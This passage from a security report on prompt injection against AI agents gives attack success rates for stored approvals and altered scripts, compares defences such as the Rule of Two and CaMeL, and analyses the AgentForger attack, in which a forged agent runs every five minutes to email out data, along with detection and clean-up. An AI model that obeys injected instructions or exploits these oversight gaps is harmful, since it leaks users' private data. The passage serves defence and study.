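The table gives success rates after 64 tasks for the four models that were clearly affected. The columns differ in how much a single approval covers. For example, approving one email might cover all email, email to anyone at the same company, or email to the same person.

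| Model | Approval covers the whole tool | Approval covers the same domain or site | Approval covers the exact recipient or file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.1% | 11.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

Narrower approvals are therefore a large improvement, though users have to answer some extra questions. However, the rates probably exaggerate how much stored approvals add to the risk. The experiment blocked every action that needed a new approval, so the attacks never succeeded without earlier ones. Real people sometimes approve requests they should refuse, so even an agent that always asked would not be perfectly safe.

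The study also tested real products in 55 cases where the command stayed the same but something around it had changed, such as a script's contents or the program that a command's name refers to. Stored approvals raised the success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points across Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose. In one case, a user let Goose run a test script, and the researchers then added a harmless step to the script. Goose ran the altered version without asking in all five attempts. The researchers picked cases where such a change would matter, so the average doesn't describe everyday work.

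Remembering the exact command isn't enough, because the contents of an approved script can change. Codex was the most careful of the three agents, but the success rate of attacks against it still rose by 30 points when this happened. That number is rough because only two cases tested this.

Zhang and colleagues propose tying each approval to the context that justified it. The agent would record everything that determines what the action does: the program behind the command, the contents of any script, the libraries it loads, its settings and the project it belongs to. Before reusing the approval, the agent would check whether any of these had changed. If a change altered what the action does, the agent would ask the user again and show what had changed.

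Nobody yet knows the smallest set of facts an agent needs to check, and the study leaves this to future work. Attackers will exploit the facts an agent ignores, but if it checks too many, a programmer who edits a script twenty times a day will get twenty approval requests and may start approving them unread. Cancelling all approvals at the end of each task avoids this choice, but people who use an agent for the same work every day would have to approve the same actions each time.

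### How much a better model helps

A model that ignores injected instructions makes most of these attacks harder. The AgentDojo tests by Zhang and colleagues show how much models differ in this. The table gives the share of cases in which each model tried to follow the injected instructions, before it had any stored approvals to rely on.

| Model | Tried the harmful action |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90.3% |
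| GPT-4.1 | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% |

For Claude Sonnet 5, that is one case in 508. A company could prevent nearly all of these attacks just by switching from the worst of these models to the best, though the better model might cost more to run.

The ranking is less reliable than the gap suggests. Every case used the same wording around the attacker's goal, and the attacker couldn't revise it. Claude Sonnet 5 did much worse in *BrowseSafe++*, where the attacker could revise the wording. A low rate may also reflect lack of skill. When Llama's harmful actions ran, they achieved the attacker's goal at most 15 per cent of the time, so the model may have been bad at following the injected order. Several of the models are also small or old, so the results are weak evidence of how the best models from each company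 would do.

Companies test their own models more rigorously. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that learns by trial and error, meant to help OpenAI find and fix weaknesses before criminals do. Zenity still reported working attacks on Atlas the following month.

Another common defence is a filter designed to recognise malicious text before the model reads it. OpenAI says such filters don't usually catch well-developed attacks, which increasingly resemble the tricks that swindlers use on people. Its example is a 2025 email that looked like an ordinary follow-up about staff restructuring. In testing, the email succeeded half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's messages. To catch it, a filter would have had to detect that the meeting mentioned in the email had never happened.

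### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company caps refunds. Makers can similarly limit what an agent can do.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a simple test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

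- it processes input that an outsider could have written
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world

The last property makes the rule broader than Willison's "lethal trifecta", because it also covers an agent that can delete files but can't send anything out.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, which would normally have all three properties. The maker could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, but it would then miss messages from new customers. The maker could give it no real data, but it would then be useful only for testing. Or the maker could let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The last option keeps most of the assistant's value, but the user has to read every draft and may not do so when in a hurry.

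The rule applies to a session, a period that the model starts with no earlier text. An agent's memory weakens that boundary, because a line saved from a stranger's email can return in a later session that seems to contain only trusted material. A maker who follows the rule would have to treat saved text as untrusted too, which would make the agent less useful.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't suit agents running in the background, because nobody is there to approve their actions. These persistent agents are the ones that most need a limit. Meta suggests that a second AI system might eventually supervise them, but an attacker could try to deceive that system too. Meta doesn't report any tests of agents built to the rule, so the case for it rests on the reasoning that an attacker can steal data only if the data reaches the model and then gets out.

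Other designs set limits for each request. Progent reads the user's request and writes a policy stating which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. If the user asks for a summary of this week's invoices, the agent might be allowed to read mail but not send it. When Zhang and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, no more than 0.9 per cent of attacks succeeded, even after 64 earlier tasks. A stricter method, PAuth, allows only actions that the current task justifies. It stopped every attack, which was inevitable because each harmful action lay outside the user's task. The study doesn't report how often either method blocked something the user wanted.

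CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, goes further by separating planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails or documents and returns the values the program needs, such as a name or an address. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

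Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's note. An instruction hidden in the note can't add a new step, because the program already exists, but it could still replace the colleague's address with the attacker's. The software would have a record that the address came from the note, so a rule could require the user's approval before the agent sends anything there.

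This gives much firmer protection than training a model to be suspicious, but someone has to write the rules. It also suits a task like "send the report to Anna", which can be turned into a program in advance, better than "deal with whatever this email asks for", where the steps depend on text that the planning model isn't allowed to see. CaMeL also doesn't stop a document from misleading the second model about facts, so a summary can still be wrong.

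Progent, PAuth and CaMeL all treat the user's request as genuine and defend it against every other input, but a tampered link attacks the request itself.

### AgentForger against each defence

The table gives the likely effect of each defence on AgentForger, judging by Zenity Labs' description of the attack.

| Defence | Likely effect on AgentForger | What the attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
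| The page fills in the text but never submits it | Stops the one-click attack | Persuade the employee to press "send" |
| A separate screen confirms approvals, schedules and publishing | Stops the agent from going live unless the employee agrees | Have the preview read data, but not send it without approval |
| A new agent has its own identity and no access | Stops it from using the employee's old connections | Persuade the employee to grant access |
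| The Rule of Two, enforced by the platform | Limits the harm, because sending needs approval | Have the agent read mail and files |
| Short-lived tokens, renewed automatically | Almost none | Continue as before |
| Link safeguards for agents | None, because the data left by email | Continue as before |
| A policy or program based on the user's request | Little, because the attacker wrote the request | Continue, unless a fixed rule forbids the action |
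| A model that resists prompt injection | Little, for the same reason | Continue, unless the model refuses an order as harmful |

The page is the only place where a single measure would have stopped the demonstrated attack before ChatGPT built anything. That measure would also have inconvenienced users the least.

Protecting only the approval setting would still have left an agent running every five minutes. If schedules and publishing had also required confirmation, the employee would have had an unpublished draft and perhaps one preview run.

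A separate identity would have worked only if the builder couldn't grant the new agent access by itself. Otherwise, the link could have included an instruction to do so. Like the Rule of Two, this protection depends on software that doesn't take instructions from the conversation.

Some of the harm would have been hard to prevent once the agent was live. Zenity Labs had the agent search mail, chat and shared files together, which is what an employee might want from a "Chief of Staff" agent. If each agent had been limited to one project's files, the attacker would have got those files but probably not the company-wide list of salaries. But that limit would also have stopped the agent from preparing a briefing on the whole company for an honest user.

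## How is a hijacked agent found and removed?

Security teams often notice a stolen account because of an unusual login, such as one from an unfamiliar country or device. A hijacked agent may not produce one. AgentForger used the employee's own session and existing connections, and its scheduled tasks ran on OpenAI's servers, where security software on the employee's computer could not monitor them.

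The records can even point to the wrong person. Elastic, which makes log-search software, publishes a sample of ChatGPT's agent logs that includes the user who published an agent. In an attack like AgentForger, that user would presumably be the victim. An investigator should ask the employee about the agent before treating them as a suspect.

### Signs of a hijacked agent

OpenAI lets some customers export logs of agents' runs and triggers, changes to the agents, and their use of connectors and memory. Elastic lists the individual fields in these logs, which show how useful the logs would be for finding a forged agent.

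| Sign | Where it shows in OpenAI's logs | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An agent its owner doesn't recognise | The event for its creation or publication, with the user's name | A forgotten test |
| Approvals switched off | The approval setting for each connector | A report that runs overnight |
| Dense schedules | The number of runs, because the log leaves out the values of a schedule's settings | An agent that sorts support requests |
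| Regular mail to one outside address | The sending action, but apparently not the address | Updates to a client |
| Reads across many services in one run | Connector calls with the same run identifier | A morning briefing |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. The agent in Elastic's sample has approvals set to "never", but it is a sales assistant whose only connector is read-only. The same setting deserves a closer look on an agent that can send mail, especially if the agent also runs every few minutes.

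Investigators should count runs by agent, not by schedule. Each scheduled run carries its schedule's identifier, but AgentForger used twelve hourly schedules, so a search for schedules that run unusually often would have found nothing. A count by agent would have shown 288 runs a day, compared with 24 for an agent on a single hourly schedule. A jump in spending is another clue, though as of April 2026 OpenAI offered no spending alerts for individual agents.

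The mail service's own record of sent messages is probably the best place to look for the outside address. OpenAI also logs requests to connected apps, including their content, but Elastic doesn't make clear whether this log includes requests from agents. A log of newly connected apps would not have helped with AgentForger, which made no new connections.

### Who has the logs, and for how long

OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes these logs as available only to Enterprise and Edu customers. Business customers can use Workspace Agents too, but they have to rely on what ChatGPT displays. According to OpenAI, each agent has an analytics page that shows its number of runs over time. More than 2,000 runs in a week would be suspicious if nobody remembers building the agent.

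OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days, so a customer who wants older records has to save copies. Zenity made the AgentForger flaw public 45 days after OpenAI fixed it. By then, any logs of agents being created through the flaw had expired, unless the customer had saved them. Customers could still look through their existing agents, but they would not find one that somebody had already deleted. Zenity says there is no evidence of real attacks through the flaw, but it doesn't say who checked or what records they used.

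Microsoft lists its own agents separately, on the "All agents" page of the Microsoft 365 admin centre, where administrators can look for agents that nobody recognises. Customers can also connect ChatGPT Enterprise to Microsoft Purview, a compliance tool, to review activity in ChatGPT and Microsoft products together.

### What monitoring products claim

Zenity sells a product that checks agents' settings and monitors their activity. The company claims the product would flag a forged agent's disabled approvals, raise an alert if the agent tried to email files to an outsider, and let the customer delete the agent. The claim is plausible because these checks match the signs of a hijacked agent well.

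But Zenity overstates its product's abilities when it says it can identify such an agent's malicious intent "before damage occurs". OpenAI says that 99 per cent of events reach its exported logs within 30 minutes, and AgentForger's agent ran as soon as the builder had finished. A product that relied on those logs could easily send its first alert after the first theft. Zenity describes its monitoring as near real time, but doesn't say how long an alert takes.

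Zenity also gives no figures for missed attacks or false alarms, and cites no outside test of the product. The closest independent evidence is the test by Xie and colleagues, in which four detection programs missed most planted instructions. But that test measured whether software could recognise malicious text, not whether it could notice an agent emailing a stranger every five minutes. A customer could run a fairer test by building a harmless agent with AgentForger's settings and timing how long the product takes to report it.

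### The order of clean-up

A responder working alone should take these steps in order:

1. Stop the agent and its schedules. Until then, it can keep sending out data while the responder works.
2. Revoke its connectors and tokens, so that another agent or a stolen token can't use the same access.
3. End the user's sessions, because an attacker who has one could build a replacement agent.
4. Inspect memory and instruction files for anything that could hijack the user's other agents.
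5. Replace every secret the agent could read. If the responder does this while the agent is still running, it may find the new passwords too.
6. Warn everyone who received a message from the agent.

If a second person is available, they should immediately start sending the warnings and changing any password the agent is known to have sent out, since neither task has to wait for the memory inspection to finish.

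Deleting a ChatGPT agent can destroy evidence. OpenAI warns that deletion is permanent, so the responder should first copy the agent's instructions, schedules and version history. Enterprise customers who save their logs may already have the instructions. Administrators can unpublish an agent instead, but OpenAI doesn't say whether this stops its schedules, so deletion is the safer way to stop it.

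Notion's *Manage Custom Agents with the Admin API* describes how administrators of the workplace app can switch off one agent, or pause all of them, without losing the agents' settings. Microsoft 365 administrators can also block an agent, but blocking an agent built with SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry affects only its availability in Copilot Chat. The responder would then have to stop it in the product where it was built.

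Besides running on a schedule, ChatGPT agents can respond to Slack messages or to requests from other software, which need their own access token. The responder should disconnect the Slack channel and revoke any such token that the attacker could have obtained. If somebody altered a legitimate agent, the owner can republish an earlier version, but should also check the agent's schedules and memory.

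Revoking the employee's tokens would leave an agent's shared connection working. The responder should therefore look up which account each connector uses, disconnect the connector in ChatGPT, and revoke its access at the service.

ChatGPT keeps an agent's memory separately for each user and each Slack channel, so cleaning one leaves the others unchanged. The responder can start with the logs, which list the memory files the agent read, wrote or deleted, but has to open the files to see what the agent wrote.

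Replacing every secret the agent could read may be a lot of work, since old passwords turn up in chat channels and shared documents across a company. It makes sense to start with secrets the agent sent out, then replace those in material it opened, and finally those it could have reached but apparently didn't. The responder shouldn't skip the last group unless the logs are complete.

The warning should come from a different account, because the recipients have just received convincing false messages from the employee's account. It should identify those messages and tell anyone who entered a password on a linked page to change that password.

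### What a password change leaves working

Changing the employee's password may not affect the agent. Many workplaces manage logins through Microsoft Entra ID, which issues refresh tokens to apps. Microsoft sets different rules for tokens held by apps on a user's device and those held by "confidential clients", which are typically apps that run on a server and can store a secret securely there. The table shows the rules as of July 2025 for users who sign in with a password.

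| Event | Token on the user's device | Token held by a confidential client |
|---|---|---|
| The user changes the password | Cancelled | Keeps working |
| An administrator resets it in the Azure portal | Cancelled | Keeps working |
| An administrator resets it in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| The user signs out everywhere through single sign-out | Keeps working | Keeps working |
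| The user or an administrator revokes all refresh tokens | Cancelled | Cancelled |

ChatGPT's Outlook connector is probably a confidential client, because it runs on OpenAI's servers. If so, the agent could still read the employee's mail after the employee changed their password. An administrator's password reset might stop it, depending on which of Microsoft's websites they used. A refresh token normally lasts 90 days, but the app gets a new one each time it uses the old one, so an agent that runs often may never reach the limit.

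Revoking all refresh tokens is more dependable. Microsoft says this also cancels the session cookies in the user's browser, though it may take a few minutes. It doesn't work for guests from another organisation, whose own administrators have to do it. An access token the app already has can keep working until it expires, which Microsoft says happens after one hour by default. Some apps get tokens that last up to 28 hours, according to Microsoft, but these work with services that can cancel access early when an administrator revokes it.

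None of this affects sessions or tokens that other companies issued. Microsoft can't directly end a session that another application started, so the responder has to sign the user out of Slack and ChatGPT separately. ChatGPT also runs the agent's schedules, which would keep starting the agent even if it could no longer open Outlook. If the employee later reconnected Outlook, the agent might regain access.

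Other login services also separate tokens from passwords. On Auth0's community forum, a reply to adam.bate in *Is it possible to revoke refresh token when user changes password* explains that Microsoft doesn't notify Auth0 when a user changes their Microsoft password, so the customer has to revoke Auth0's tokens separately. *Revoke refresh token after password expiration?*, a thread on Okta's developer forum, describes a token that still worked after the password had expired. Forum replies are weaker evidence than official documentation, but they are a good reason to revoke tokens explicitly rather than rely on a new password.

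### Eight hours of five-minute runs

Suppose a forged agent starts at 09:00 and runs every five minutes, the interval The Decoder reports for AgentForger's agent. If the employee finds it at 17:00, it will have run 96 times.

By OpenAI's figures, the agent's creation would almost certainly have been in the exported logs by 09:30, when the agent had run six times. An alert that someone acted on immediately would have prevented the other 90 runs. But few companies would react that quickly, and one that checked its logs once a day would have gained nothing.

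The agent does little when it finds no new instructions, so not every one of the 96 runs is a theft. The responder can use the run identifiers to find the runs in which the agent searched files or sent messages. The table shows what could happen if the responder delayed one step by 16 hours, until 09:00 the next day.

| Delayed step | What it leaves open overnight |
|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | Another 192 runs, for a total of 288 |
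| Revoking connectors and tokens | Access that another agent or a stolen token could use |
| Ending sessions | A way to build a new agent, if the attacker has a session |
| Inspecting memory and instruction files | Planted instructions that the user's other agents may follow |
| Replacing secrets | Logins with any password the agent has already sent out |
| Warning recipients | Colleagues entering passwords on a fake login page, or approving a false payment |

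If the responder changed only the employee's Microsoft password, the agent would probably complete all 192 overnight runs with its access intact. If they revoked the Microsoft tokens but left the agent running, it could use an existing access token for up to an hour, or about 12 more runs. After that, it couldn't read new orders in Outlook, but it could still reach Slack and Google Drive if its existing instructions told it to.

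Deleting the agent at 17:00 would stop further runs, but the logs might not show the last ones until 17:30 or slightly later. The responder should then check the logs again for late entries and for any other agent that is still running. They should also check the login records from 09:00 onward for every service whose password the agent found, because the attacker could have been using a password since the first run.
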